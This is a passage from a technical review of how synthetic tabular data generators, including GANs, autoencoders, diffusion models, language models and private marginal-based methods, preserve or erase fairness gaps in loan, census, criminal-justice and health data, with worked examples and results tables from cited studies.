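A decision tree can capture interactions without anyone specifying them in advance. It splits the records into smaller and smaller groups and draws each new value from the real records in the matching group. But it usually chooses the split that best separates approvals from rejections at that step. Separating Northgate from the other branches doesn't help at first, because both groups have an approval rate of 60%. Separating men from women barely helps, because their rates are 60.3% and 59.7%. The tree would reproduce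 the gap between men and women at Northgate only if it first split by sex for some other reason and then separated Northgate from the rest.

### Neural networks

CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into rows, and a discriminator tries to tell those rows from real ones. *Modeling Tabular data using Conditional GAN* (2019) adapts this design to tables in three ways. It represents each number by the peak it belongs to in the column's distribution and its position within that peak. It makes the generator produce rows with a particular value in one column, such as "branch = Northgate". It also chooses these values so that rare categories appear more often in training. According to *A Comparative Study of Open-Source Libraries for Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025), the discriminator also evaluates several rows together, which helps prevent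 mode collapse, where a generator produces only a few kinds of row.

The extra training on rare categories would help only partly with Northgate, because it balances one column at a time. If women were 5% of Northgate's applicants, a request for Northgate rows would still be matched with real rows that were 95% men. The training procedure does not specifically check whether men and women at the branch have different approval rates.

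TVAE has one network that compresses each row into a short list of numbers, with some noise added, and another that reconstructs the row from the list. It generates new rows by decoding random lists. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises lists that stray too far from a standard bell curve. This pushes the lists for similar rows close together, and the noise makes them overlap. If the lists for women at Northgate overlap with those for women elsewhere, the decoder will give both groups an approval rate between their original rates.

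Diffusion models add noise to real rows in small steps and train a network to reverse the process. The network estimates each clean value from the noisy values in all the columns, so it can learn interactions of any order. Flow-matching models are closely related, and Zhang found that one of them, TabbyFlow, recovered the rule for a column that was the XOR of two others.

On real data, however, TabbyFlow and the diffusion model TabDiff both lost some of the dependence between columns. Zhang trained a classifier to distinguish real rows from synthetic ones, then repeated the test after shuffling every column in both tables. The difference between the two scores measures how much easier the synthetic table is to detect because its columns are related in the wrong way. The difference was about 0.05 for both generators on the Adult census data. Making TabbyFlow 16 times larger did not reduce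 it, while making the network an eighth as wide doubled it. Zhang attributes the loss to training, which scores each column separately and so does not directly reward the model for getting combinations right. Zhang inferred this by ruling out other causes, but did not test a training method that does reward combinations.

Doubling the lost dependence made no measurable difference to classifiers trained on the synthetic data, so a vendor who reports only that such classifiers perform well could overlook a substantial loss.

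### Language models

One way to generate tables with a language model, used by GReaT, is to fine-tune the model on rows written out as text and then have it write new ones. The model writes one value at a time, so each value can depend only on the values before it. If the decision comes before the branch, for example, the model has to generate the decision first and then a branch that fits it. GReaT varies the order of the columns, but Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik (2025) argue in *TabStruct* that this does not solve the problem and can make the results worse.

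The other way is to put some real rows in the prompt and ask for more like them. In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) treat the output as a mixture of the rows the model would write without examples and the patterns in the examples. They found that biases tied to particular combinations of attributes carried over from the examples to the synthetic rows, so a local gap can survive if the prompt contains it.

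Most prompts would not contain the Northgate gap. If a prompt has 80 rows chosen at random from the bank's table, there is a 45% chance that none is from Northgate and a 67% chance that none is from a woman there. The model would then have to rely on its original training. Even the group gap varies widely in so few rows. Recasens and colleagues found that 95% of random prompts of 80 records from the Adult dataset had parity gaps between 0.04 and 0.37.

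Jiang and colleagues compared 13 generators on 29 datasets, including six with causal structures that experts had validated. These structures imply statements such as "the decision is independent of sex, given income and occupation", which amounts to saying that the conditional gap is zero. The benchmark tests how many of the statements hold in the synthetic data. The table gives the average results on a scale that runs from the worst performer on each dataset to the best:

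| Generator | Type | Statements about the target column | Statements about all columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN | Bayesian network | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| CTGAN | Adversarial networks | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| TVAE | Autoencoder | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| TabDDPM | Diffusion | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| TabSyn | Diffusion | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| TabDiff | Diffusion | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| GReaT | Language model | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Real training data | | 0.89 | 1.00 |

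Jiang and colleagues conclude that diffusion models capture the structure of a whole table best. But an auditor cares most about the decision column, and TabDDPM does poorly on the target even though it does very well across all columns. The target scores are also based only on statements that a dependence is absent, so a generator that erased a real gap would not score lower. The scores for all columns include dependences that are present, but the tests check only whether a dependence exists, so a gap that fell from 0.6 to 0.2 could still pass.

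### Smoothing and rare records

All these generators have to balance fitting patterns in small parts of the data against the risk of fitting chance patterns. Suppose a model gives everyone at Northgate a 60% chance of approval instead of using the true rates. This raises the average log loss, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities fit the data, by only 0.002 per applicant. The loss on the decision column is about 0.67 even with the true rates at every branch. Most training methods penalise complexity to reduce the risk of fitting chance patterns, and a very small penalty is enough to outweigh a gain of 0.002.

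Decruyenaere and colleagues call the result regularisation bias. They point out that in deep generators this penalty is tuned for good overall prediction rather than for accurate estimates of any particular quantity. They expect the bias to be worst for relationships among many columns, and to shrink more slowly than ordinary sampling error as the data grow.

Smoothing shrinks a local gap and spreads it over a wider range. Suppose a lender's approval rate is 0.8 higher for men than for women among applicants earning $30,000 to $32,000, and equal for everyone else. If the generator in effect averages over a window of $8,000, the largest gap in the synthetic data will be 0.2, but it will cover a much wider range of incomes. If men and women are spread evenly over incomes, the average gap across all applicants, or parity gap, is unchanged. However, the women who were treated worst look much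 less disadvantaged than they were, and some women whom the lender treated the same as men appear disadvantaged too.

Rare records can disappear. In each column, MST merges all values whose noisy counts are below three times the standard deviation of the noise, and at the end it divides the merged records evenly among the original values. With a standard deviation of 50, as in the census example, a branch with 100 applicants would usually be merged with other small branches. If one of them discriminated, its refusals would be spread across all of them. *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms* (2023) reports that MST produced generally useful records from recent US survey data, but that the marginals it chose missed some constraints that apply only to children.

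Such losses were common in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, judging by two scores. Alpha-precision measures how many synthetic records are in the region where most real records are. Beta-recall measures how many real records are in the region that the synthetic ones cover, so it falls when a generator leaves out unusual people. Both scores are relative to the best and worst performers, so they are not percentages of records. On real-world datasets, the real training data scored 1.00 on both. All 13 generators scored above 0.5 for alpha-precision, but 12 of them scored 0.30 or less for beta-recall. The exception was SMOTE, which makes new records by interpolating between real ones and offers little privacy. The others mostly produce plausible people but cover the range of real people less well, and the unusual people they leave out may well include those who were treated in an unusual way.

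### Privacy noise in small cells

Differentially private generators add the same amount of noise to a count of 10 as to a count of 10,000. Suppose a marginal gives the numbers of women approved and refused, each with noise of standard deviation 10, and the true approval rate is 0.3:

| Women in the cell | Error from sampling | Error from privacy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
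| 100 | 0.046 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 0.14 | Too large for the rate to mean anything |

When a group is ten times smaller, its sampling error is about three times larger, but its error from privacy noise is ten times larger. The parity gap can therefore be almost exact in a table whose conditional gaps are mostly noise. If a generator measured sex, branch and decision together at this noise level, the synthetic data would still show the gap of 0.6 at Northgate, with an error of about 0.12 from the noise, but not if Northgate had only ten women.

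Noise can also remove a group. Only 23 of the 1,000 people in the census example were women in the labour force. After McKenna and colleagues added noise, the count was −21. Their software then looked for possible counts that fitted all the noisy ones, and it set this one to 0. The synthetic table would have no women in the labour force, so nobody could compare them with the men.

### Independent draws and sharpened rules

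The usual last step is to draw each row at random, independently of the others, and this can create erratic treatment. Suppose a real rule approves everyone in some region, such as applicants with high incomes and no debts, and the generator learns an approval rate of 0.9. Two real neighbours always get the same decision. Two synthetic neighbours get different ones with probability

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

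Consistency in the region falls from 1 to 0.82 on average, however many neighbours we use. Suppose half of the men and half of the women are in this region, and the bank refuses everyone outside it, where the generator learns an approval rate of 0.1. The overall approval rate is then 0.5 for both sexes in both the real and synthetic tables, so the parity gap is still 0. But in the synthetic table, the bank appears to refuse one in ten of its best applicants for no reason, even though it follows a fixed rule.

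MST and AIM round the model's expected counts to whole numbers instead of drawing rows independently, which keeps the synthetic counts closer to the model's. In the census example, the model had 437 people outside the labour force. Rounding gave 437, while independent draws gave 468. Rounding does not improve consistency, though. If 90 out of 100 people in a region are approved, two people chosen at random from the 100 still get different decisions with probability 0.18.

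The opposite can happen if a generator exaggerates the most common outcome in each group. Suppose a lender approves a random 60% of men and 40% of women in some region. Two men receive different decisions with probability 0.48. A generator that approves every man and refuses every woman would reduce this to 0, so the lender would appear consistent within each sex, but the gap in approval rates between men and women would grow from 0.2 to 1.

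This could come from mode collapse, or from a pipeline that generates applicants first and then gives each one the most likely decision. Language models have a milder version of the same problem, because users often lower the "temperature" setting, which makes likely words even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of each choice are squared. Men's approval rate would rise from 0.6 to 0.69 and women's would fall from 0.4 to 0.31, so the gap would almost double to 0.38. The chance that two men disagree would fall only to 0.43.

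Measured unfairness to individuals can therefore go up or down, depending on the generator and the lender. It can also stay the same while discrimination disappears. At Northgate, if we choose neighbours without regard to sex, the average consistency is about 1 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52. A generator that gives both sexes an approval rate of 60% removes the gap of 0.6 between their rates, but consistency is still about 0.52.

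### The number of records

Consistency can change even with a perfect generator if the synthetic table has a different number of rows from the real one. In a larger table, a person's nearest neighbours are closer. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh, 2026) uses the standard result that this distance is proportional to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of rows and d is the number of columns. With a tenth as many rows, neighbours are 10 times farther away if there is one column, but about 1.6 times farther if there are five.

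The effect on consistency depends on the lender's rule. Suppose the lender approves everyone on one side of a boundary, such as a minimum credit score calculated from five columns, and refuses everyone else. Only people close to the boundary have both approved and refused neighbours, and the width of the strip they occupy is proportional to the distance between neighbours. If the real table has 10,000 records and a consistency of 0.90, a table of 1,000 records drawn from exactly the same distribution would score about 0.84, and one of 100,000 records would score about 0.94.

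The lender treats people the same way in all three tables, so the drop to 0.84 is only an apparent loss. Analysts can avoid it by generating as many synthetic records as there are real ones, but they are free to choose another number. Andrey and colleagues, for instance, generated 500,000 records from a training set of about 390,000. It also helps to report the distances between neighbours, because a generator that leaves out unusual people packs the remaining records closer together, which has an effect similar to adding rows.

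### Approximation and estimation errors

More data or less noise can help a data holder recover a gap that the generator lost through estimation error, but not one lost through approximation error, where the generator cannot represent the pattern at all. Andrey and colleagues separate the two errors by experiment. They measure how accurately generators reproduce each group's records, not conditional gaps, but the same errors affect both.

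The first experiments used the six-column data that PrivBayes copied almost perfectly. The data were artificial, so Andrey and colleagues could tell which generators were capable of representing the distributions. They then changed one thing at a time:

- When one group's share of the records fell from 50% to 10%, every generator reproduced that group less accurately than the other, including generators that could represent the distribution. This is estimation error.
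- When one group had a more complicated pattern of dependence and the groups were equal in size, generators that were too simple for the pattern, such as MST, nearly always did worse on that group. This is approximation error.
- When the smaller group also had the more complicated pattern, the two errors added up for those generators.

A version of AIM without privacy noise also did worse on the combination, although it had handled the complicated pattern well when the groups were equal. Andrey and colleagues suggest that it chose a structure that suited the majority but was too simple for the minority. That would be an estimation error, since AIM could represent the right structure. A local gap could be lost in the same way, because the best structure for the whole table may omit dependences that matter for a few people.

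The second set of experiments used American census survey data and compared two ways of fitting each generator: one model for everybody, or a separate model for each combination of race and sex. The table gives the average total variation distance between real and synthetic data over all pairs of columns:

| Generator | White men, one model | Black men, one model | White men, separate models | Black men, separate models |
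|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST, ε = 1 | 0.079 | 0.163 | 0.056 | 0.164 |
| MST, no noise | 0.076 | 0.160 | 0.048 | 0.069 |
| GreedyBayes, two parents | 0.057 | 0.156 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| GreedyBayes, four parents | 0.033 | 0.101 | 0.015 | 0.040 |
| AIM, no noise | 0.032 | 0.120 | 0.016 | 0.030 |

Removing the noise from MST made almost no difference when there was one model for everybody, so most of its error was approximation error. GreedyBayes, a version of PrivBayes without noise, improved when each column could have four parents instead of two, which also points to approximation error. Separate models helped black men most, but not for MST at ε = 1. Noise mattered a great deal with separate models because it was the same size for the much smaller black groups.

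Fitting a separate model to each group is also a simple way to preserve conditional gaps. The Northgate gap involves three columns, but among women alone it is a relationship between two, branch and decision, and MST can select that pair. Separate models increase estimation error, especially under strict privacy.

However, more accurate pairs of columns do not guarantee more accurate predictions. Andrey and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict income. For black men, a classifier trained on MST data without noise had an AUC 0.08 lower than one trained on real data. With separate models the shortfall doubled to 0.16, even though the pairs had become much more accurate.

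### Locating the loss

A single score for the whole table is unlikely to reveal a local loss. One common score is based on training a logistic regression to tell real rows from synthetic ones. Zhang tried it on tables in which every column had been shuffled separately, leaving no relationships between columns, and on four datasets these tables still scored 0.98 or higher out of 1. A classifier based on decision trees detected the same tables easily.

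If the synthetic table is perfect except that the Northgate gap is missing, even the best classifier can tell real rows from synthetic ones only 50.15% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On Northgate's rows alone, it could be right 65% of the time. An analyst should run the test separately for each branch, or train one classifier and average its results by branch, sex and decision. With many branches, some will appear to differ by chance, so the analyst should compare the results with those from the same test on two random halves of the real data.

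Beta-recall can also help because it starts with a yes or no for each real record, and an analyst can average these by group to see who is missing from the synthetic table. But it would miss the Northgate gap if it used all the columns at once. A woman the branch refused probably has a close synthetic match who was approved, because one different value barely changes the distance in a table of 50 columns. Comparing real refused applicants only with synthetic refused applicants would solve this.

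AIM can calculate an upper limit on the error in each marginal on the user's list without using more of the privacy budget. If the list includes sex, branch and decision together, a user without access to the real data can check whether the synthetic counts are accurate enough to estimate a conditional gap. McKenna and colleagues give no such guarantee for marginals that are not on the list.

The other checks need real records, preferably ones that the generator did not use. Hassanat and colleagues show that reusing the training data can be misleading in their study of oversampling, in which analysts add synthetic examples of a rare class, such as patients with a disease. The usual check is whether the nearest real record to each synthetic one belongs to the rare class. It often does, because the synthetic record was made from that neighbour. On a diabetes dataset, 30 of 91 methods passed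 this check, but none passed when the synthetic records were compared with real records that had been held back. Similarly, a generator whose output stays close to its training records could seem to reproduce the treatment of individuals when compared with those records, but much less so when compared with other people from the same population.

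## Experiments on group-level metrics

Yuan and Wang compared group metrics on real and synthetic records from the Adult census data, the COMPAS reoffending data and the set of hospital patients. They fitted a generator to each source with a privacy budget ε of 1 and drew 100 synthetic tables from each generator. They then took five models that other people had tuned on the real data, and measured six kinds of gap between men and women on the real and synthetic records. They concluded that synthetic data generally preserve fairness properties, based on average differences below 0.1.

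The demographic parity gap nevertheless shrank in all five tests, by between 38% and 97%:

| Data and model | Parity gap, real | Parity gap, synthetic | Average difference over six measures | The same average if every synthetic gap were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 0.1933 | 0.0114 | 0.077 | 0.092 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.0139 | 0.0047 | 0.083 | 0.097 |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | 0.1721 | 0.0046 | 0.094 | 0.111 |
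| COMPAS, random forest | 0.1310 | 0.0809 | 0.073 | 0.087 |
| Hospital patients, random forest | 0.0135 | 0.0015 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

The last column is the average of the six real gaps. A synthetic table with no gaps would therefore have passed in four of the five tests, not just on the hospital data.

Averaging hides the loss because several of the real gaps were small. The parity gap for the random forest on Adult changed by 0.18, but three of the other five real gaps were 0.025 or less, so even erasing them would add almost nothing to the average change.

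The synthetic figures may even overstate how much bias survived. Each measure is an absolute value, so chance differences between men and women do not cancel out when averaged over 100 tables. If a model predicts a high income for men and women at the same rate of one in five, random samples of 20,000 men and 10,000 women will still show an average absolute gap of about 0.004. The synthetic gaps of 0.0047 and 0.0046 on Adult are therefore hardly distinguishable from zero.

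On COMPAS, the equalized odds gap rose from 0.018 to 0.083 among people who reoffended and from 0.025 to 0.080 among those who did not. Both synthetic values almost equal the synthetic parity gap of 0.081. We would expect this if the synthetic outcome column had little connection with the model's predictions, because separating people by outcome would then make no difference. An auditor using the synthetic tables would underestimate bias on one metric and overestimate the equalized odds gaps by a factor of three to five.

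Yuan and Wang expected the predictive parity gap to be the hardest to reproduce because its numerator and denominator both depend on the model's output, which the generator is not trained on. Their results only partly fit this expectation, since for two of the three Adult models, the error in the demographic parity gap was larger than the error in either form of predictive parity they measured.

Adding the pair of protected attribute and outcome, (S, Y), to the generator made the synthetic copies more accurate overall and reduced the error in predictive parity on COMPAS. Yuan and Wang give no figures, so it is unclear how much of the lost parity gap this restored.

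### Real inputs with an estimated protected attribute

Testing existing models on synthetic records can give nearly the right gaps between groups. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that has its applicants' savings and occupations but not their race. A census table has both race and occupation, so the bank can add a race to each applicant's record, drawn from the census distribution of race for that applicant's occupation.

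They simulated this with Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants. For each dataset, they kept 30% of the records for testing and split the columns of the rest between two tables with one column in common. They joined the tables in three ways, with two choices of shared column, to make six synthetic versions of each dataset. They trained a decision tree on the table without protected attributes, then compared its metrics on the real test records and on the synthetic records.

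The next table shows how far the disparate impact ratio on synthetic records was from the ratio on real records. For comparison, it includes CTGAN, which was trained on the complete data, and a baseline that treats all columns as independent.

| Data and protected attribute | Six joined versions | CTGAN | Independent columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.002 to 0.162 | 0.048 | 0.669 |
| Adult, race | 0.063 to 0.144 | 0.003 | 0.390 |
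| COMPAS, sex | 0.016 to 0.079 | 0.351 | 0.138 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.000 to 0.057 | 0.212 | 0.211 |
| German Credit, sex | 0.015 to 0.068 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| German Credit, age | 0.170 to 0.218 | 0.199 | 0.195 |

The agreement on COMPAS, and on Adult by sex, is probably close because two of the three methods take the model's inputs from real rows and estimate only the protected attribute. Yuan and Wang's generator had to construct the combinations of inputs from a tree of pairs. Ramineni and colleagues' third method also constructs them, by sorting people into hidden types and drawing each column independently within a type. On Adult by sex, this method missed the ratio by 0.15 to 0.16, while the other two were within 0.05, which is about the difference we would expect between two random samples of that size. But by race, the third method was the most accurate of the three, so using real inputs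 doesn't fully explain the agreement.

The joined tables did no better than independent columns on German Credit, but the test set had only 300 people, about 57 of them aged 25 or under, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. If about 70% of people get a favourable prediction, two random samples of that size could have parity gaps that differ by almost 0.2.

Preserving one metric did not guarantee preserving the others. One version of Adult reproduced the disparate impact ratio by sex to within 0.002, but missed the difference in true positive rates by 0.071. Only about 500 women in the test set had high incomes, so chance could just barely produce an error that large. The third method's errors of 0.13 and 0.15 are well beyond what chance could produce.

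This approach also depends heavily on the shared column. If race is drawn from occupation alone, it becomes independent of savings among people with the same occupation, and any racial gap in the bank's model within an occupation would disappear. In the experiments, both tables came from the same dataset, whereas a bank's customers may differ from the census population. The two most direct methods help a bank that lacks demographic data, but they reuse real combinations of inputs without adding noise, so they do not make its table safe to publish.

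### Gaps in recorded outcomes

The parity gap in recorded outcomes should be easier to preserve, since it depends on only one pair of columns. Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Utility and Fairness*, measured outcome rates on Adult for seven private generators. These are the results for six of them with ε at 5, averaged over ten rounds of generation:

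| Source of the table | Women with high incomes | Men with high incomes | Parity gap | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.109 | 0.303 | 0.194 | 0.36 |
| MWEM PGM | 0.120 | 0.307 | 0.187 | 0.39 |
| MST | 0.123 | 0.297 | 0.174 | 0.41 |
| PrivBayes | 0.265 | 0.342 | 0.077 | 0.77 |
| DP-GAN | 0.061 | 0.307 | 0.246 | 0.20 |
| PATE-GAN | 0.125 | 0.144 | 0.019 | 0.87 |
| PATE-CTGAN | 0.056 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 0.97 |

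MWEM PGM is a marginal-based generator related to AIM. The last three generators in the table are adversarial networks with privacy noise added during training. The seventh generator, DP-CTGAN, produced almost no records of people with a high income.

The gaps in two random samples of about 26,000 people each would differ by less than about 0.013 in 95% of cases. Only MWEM PGM came that close to the real gap, with an error of 0.007. MST's error was 0.020, but it still kept 90% of the gap, so an auditor would probably reach the same conclusion from its table as from the real one.

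PATE-CTGAN nearly equalised the shares of high earners among women and men by cutting the women's share by about half and the men's by about four fifths. The ratio of the women's share to the men's rose from 0.36 in the real data to 0.97, which would easily pass the 80 percent rule. DP-GAN removed almost half of the high-earning women but kept the high-earning men, so the gap grew.

Such errors can also occur without privacy noise. Ramineni and colleagues measured how well CTGAN, without added noise, reproduced the joint distribution of race or sex with the outcome, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For sex on Adult, the divergence was 0.048 with CTGAN and 0.026 when each column was generated independently. For race on COMPAS, it was 0.498 and 0.058. CTGAN had access to every column, yet it reproduced these joint distributions less accurately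 than a method that ignored all relationships between columns. The divergence includes errors in group sizes, so it does not give the change in the parity gap. They used CTGAN's default settings, and tuning might have helped.

Marginal-based generators can also omit the direct link between a protected attribute and the outcome. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, report that on Adult the private marginal-based generators did not link the protected attribute directly to income in any of 15 matched comparisons. In another count, they found an average of 0.58 such links per run, so the generators probably omitted the link often but not always. Without it, the synthetic data can preserve the recorded income gap only through other columns, such as occupation.

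### Early results for models trained on synthetic data

Studies from 2022 had already found that a model trained on synthetic data can have quite different biases from one trained on real data. *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data* (Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues, 2022) used HealthGAN, an adversarial network for medical records. The researchers trained random forests on real and synthetic records, tested both on real patients' records, and repeated the experiment with ten different splits of the data.

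In a dataset on cardiovascular disease, models trained on real records had almost equal true positive rates for men and women. Models trained on synthetic records had a larger gap, so synthesis introduced a bias. In MIMIC-3, a set of intensive-care records, the synthetic data did not replicate the racial bias in the original. The share of Black patients fell from 9.9% in the original to 6.5% in the synthetic data, while the share of white patients rose from 71.2% to 75.5%.

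Changes in group size cannot explain the new gender bias, because the share of women in the cardiovascular data rose only from 65.0% to 65.5%. The generator must have changed how men's and women's records related to the disease.

Two other studies from that year examined privacy and minorities. *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Bullwinkel et al., 2022) compared four private generators and linked unfair predictions to the proportion of minority groups in the synthetic tables. According to *Where to Intervene?*, most of the generators reduced fairness, though MST did better than the adversarial networks. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2022) found that privacy noise could make group sizes more or less equal, depending on the generator. Either way, classifiers trained on the synthetic data performed worse for minorities.

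Later work supports the finding that generators differ. Even when a generator roughly reproduces the group sizes and the recorded gap between groups, a model trained on its data can still show the wrong gap.

### The same generators after training a model

Pereira and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each of their synthetic tables and tested it on real people. They also tested it on further synthetic people from the same generator, as a developer without access to real data would have to do. The results for Adult were:

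| Training data | AUC on real people | Women predicted to have high incomes | Men predicted to have high incomes | Parity gap on real people | Parity gap on synthetic people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.892 | 0.055 | 0.244 | 0.189 | |
| MWEM PGM | 0.850 | 0.042 | 0.209 | 0.168 | 0.159 |
| MST | 0.836 | 0.032 | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.072 |
| PrivBayes | 0.846 | 0.004 | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.035 |
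| DP-GAN | 0.667 | 0.199 | 0.545 | 0.346 | 0.253 |

MST kept 90% of the recorded gap, but the model trained on its data had less than half of the original model's gap. MWEM PGM was much closer, with an error of 0.021, just within the 0.023 we would expect between two random test sets of this size.

Good predictions did not guarantee the correct parity gap. The three marginal-based generators led to AUCs within 0.014 of each other but parity gaps ranging from 0.051 to 0.168.

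The gap can shrink even if women do no better. The model trained on PrivBayes data has a small gap because it made few positive predictions for anyone, predicting a high income for only 0.4% of women and 5.5% of men. The disparate impact ratio fell from 0.23 with real training data to 0.07 with PrivBayes data, which is much worse for women. With MST data the ratio was 0.28, so relative bias changed little even though the gap more than halved. Someone who looked only at the gap would conclude that both models were fairer than the one trained on real data.

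In the extreme case, the model trained on PATE-CTGAN's data never predicted a high income, so its gap was exactly zero and it had no practical use.

On COMPAS, the gap was 0.205 for the model trained on real data and about the same for models trained on data from the three marginal-based generators (0.182 with MST, 0.211 with PrivBayes and 0.218 with MWEM PGM). These differences are well within what chance could produce on a test set of about 1,400 people. Pereira and colleagues used only five columns of COMPAS, including race and the outcome, so the generators had far fewer relationships to leave out than on Adult. The model trained on DP-GAN data had a gap of 0.072 in the opposite direction, but its AUC was 0.503, which is no better than guessing.

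A third experiment used a "fair" version of COMPAS, in which Pereira and colleagues had changed the outcomes of some people near the decision boundary to remove discrimination. A model trained on the corrected real records had a gap of 0.025. A model trained on MST's copy of those records had a gap of 0.185, almost the same as with MST's copy of the uncorrected data. The gap may have returned because the correction worked by offsetting racial differences in other columns, such as prior offences, and MST kept the link between prior offences and reoffending but lost the offsetting changes. A data holder who corrects a table before synthesis therefore needs to check the synthetic copy too.

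For the marginal-based generators on Adult, testing on synthetic people gave similar gaps to testing on real people. This is an easier test than Yuan and Wang's, because the model was trained on data from the same generator that supplied the test records. Even so, the MST model's gap on COMPAS was 0.101 when tested on synthetic people and 0.182 when tested on real people. For the DP-GAN model, the gap on synthetic people was in the opposite direction to the gap on real people.

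### Healthcare data and minority groups

Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, compared five generators on two health datasets. They generated 150 synthetic tables with each generator, trained three kinds of classifier on every table, and tested the classifiers on original records that the generators had not used. One dataset had 1,879 patients, with diabetes diagnosis as the outcome. The other had 10,000 patients, with heart attack as the outcome, but these "original" patients were themselves synthetic, drawn from an artificial version of British primary care records.

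They reported each metric as the ratio of another ethnic group's value to that of Asian patients, with 1 meaning equality. Ratios of overall accuracy were mostly close to 1. On the diabetes data, for example, they were generally between 0.96 and 1.04 with CTGAN and CopulaGAN, an adversarial network that also uses copulas. But random forests trained on data from these two generators had AUCs of about 0.50, compared with 0.95 for real data. The models were about equally accurate for every group because they had not learned to make useful predictions for any group.

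Equalized odds changed much more. For logistic regressions trained on the real diabetes data, the largest ratio was 1.21. With CopulaGAN, the ratio for white patients was 2.17. Random forests and naive Bayes classifiers trained on data from DECAF, an adversarial network built on a causal graph, had ratios of 0.11 to 0.23 for some groups.

TVAE preserved equalized odds best on the diabetes data, with ratios of 0.98 to 1.14 for white and African American patients, but it produced no Asian patients in the example table that Alattal and colleagues plotted. A gap involving Asian patients could not be calculated from such a table. A model trained on it could still behave similarly for real Asian patients if their symptoms relate to diabetes in much the same way as other people's.

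BayesBoost, a generator based on Bayesian networks, creates extra records for people who are hard for a model to predict. It nearly doubled the share of some minorities, but this did not make error rates more equal on the heart data. Its equalized odds ratios for Black patients were between 1.50 and 1.71, while the largest ratio for any group with the real data was about 1.23. BayesBoost did keep the predictive parity ratios closest to equality.

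Predictive parity also reversed on the heart data. A positive prediction was more reliable for Asian patients than for Black patients with the original records, but synthetic training data generally made it more reliable for Black patients, by more than 40% with naive Bayes classifiers. Random forests trained on BayesBoost data were an exception, with a ratio of exactly 1. Asian patients were the protected group in both datasets because they were so underrepresented, and ratios based on few test patients are imprecise no matter how many synthetic tables the experiment uses.

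### Removing the gap on purpose

Golob and colleagues changed generators to make the gap smaller, which helps show where it comes from. Their method cuts links in the graph of relationships that a generator uses. The mildest version cuts only the direct link between the protected attribute and the outcome. A second version also cuts indirect links, except those through columns that the analyst considers legitimate, such as education, and the strictest cuts every path between the attribute and the outcome.

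They carried out 2,520 runs with nine generators on Adult and COMPAS. For each run, they trained a classifier on the synthetic table and measured its parity gap on real people. These are the average gaps on Adult, with the AUC in brackets:

| Type of generator | No cuts | Direct link cut | Illegitimate paths cut | All paths cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal-based | 0.210 (0.794) | 0.192 (0.795) | 0.125 (0.737) | 0.103 (0.640) |
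| Causal adversarial networks | 0.164 (0.770) | 0.144 (0.762) | 0.036 (0.612) | 0.018 (0.535) |
| Causal diffusion models | 0.159 (0.805) | 0.159 (0.805) | 0.039 (0.622) | 0.025 (0.493) |

Cutting the direct link made little difference, so on Adult most of the gap reached the classifier through other columns. A generator can therefore omit the pair (S, Y) and still produce a biased model. For the same reason, measuring this pair accurately does not guarantee the right gap in a trained model.

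Golob and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models gave the fairest data. But with every path cut, the classifier trained on the diffusion models' Adult data had an AUC of 0.493, so it could no longer predict income, which partly explains its small gap. Golob and colleagues excluded generators whose data were useless before the cuts, but not those whose data became useless afterwards.

The cuts barely affected standard measures of accuracy. Total variation distance, averaged over all pairs of columns, changed by 0.001 for the second version and 0.004 for the strictest. Generators differed from each other far more, with distances between 0.03 and 0.32. A data user who saw only the average distance could not tell that most of the gap had gone.

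The table gives the largest gap among the protected attributes in each run, so its figures are not comparable with Pereira and colleagues' gaps for sex alone. Golob and colleagues also do not report the gap for a model trained on real data. The experiment therefore shows that the type of generator affects the gap, but not which type preserves it best.

### Privacy noise and the choice of generator

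*Where to Intervene?*, by Angelozzi and Arcolezi, covers a wider range of privacy settings, with ε from 0.05 to 20. They trained three types of classifier on data from AIM and MST, with 20 random seeds and four source datasets. They conclude that private synthesis can make group disparities worse.

In their main experiments, they applied fairness corrections to the trained models. With AIM data, the corrections reduced the parity gap by an average of 0.088 and the difference in true positive rates by 0.119. A gap cannot fall by more than its own size, so the average parity gap before correction was at least 0.088. Bias clearly survived in many of these models, but we can't tell from this lower bound whether it was larger or smaller than with real training data.

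Golob and colleagues used the same benchmark with MST and XGBoost, a type of decision-tree model. Without any correction, the parity gap on COMPAS was 0.109 at ε = 1 and 0.190 at ε = 10. On Adult, it was 0.068 and 0.073. Less noise therefore restored much of the gap on COMPAS but almost none on Adult. This matches Pereira and colleagues' results for MST at ε = 5, where the gap was close to the real one on COMPAS but less than half of it on Adult. The benchmark's Adult table has more columns than its COMPAS table and nine times as many people, so noise should matter less on Adult and missing relationships should matter more. Relaxing the privacy setting may therefore weaken privacy without recovering the gap.

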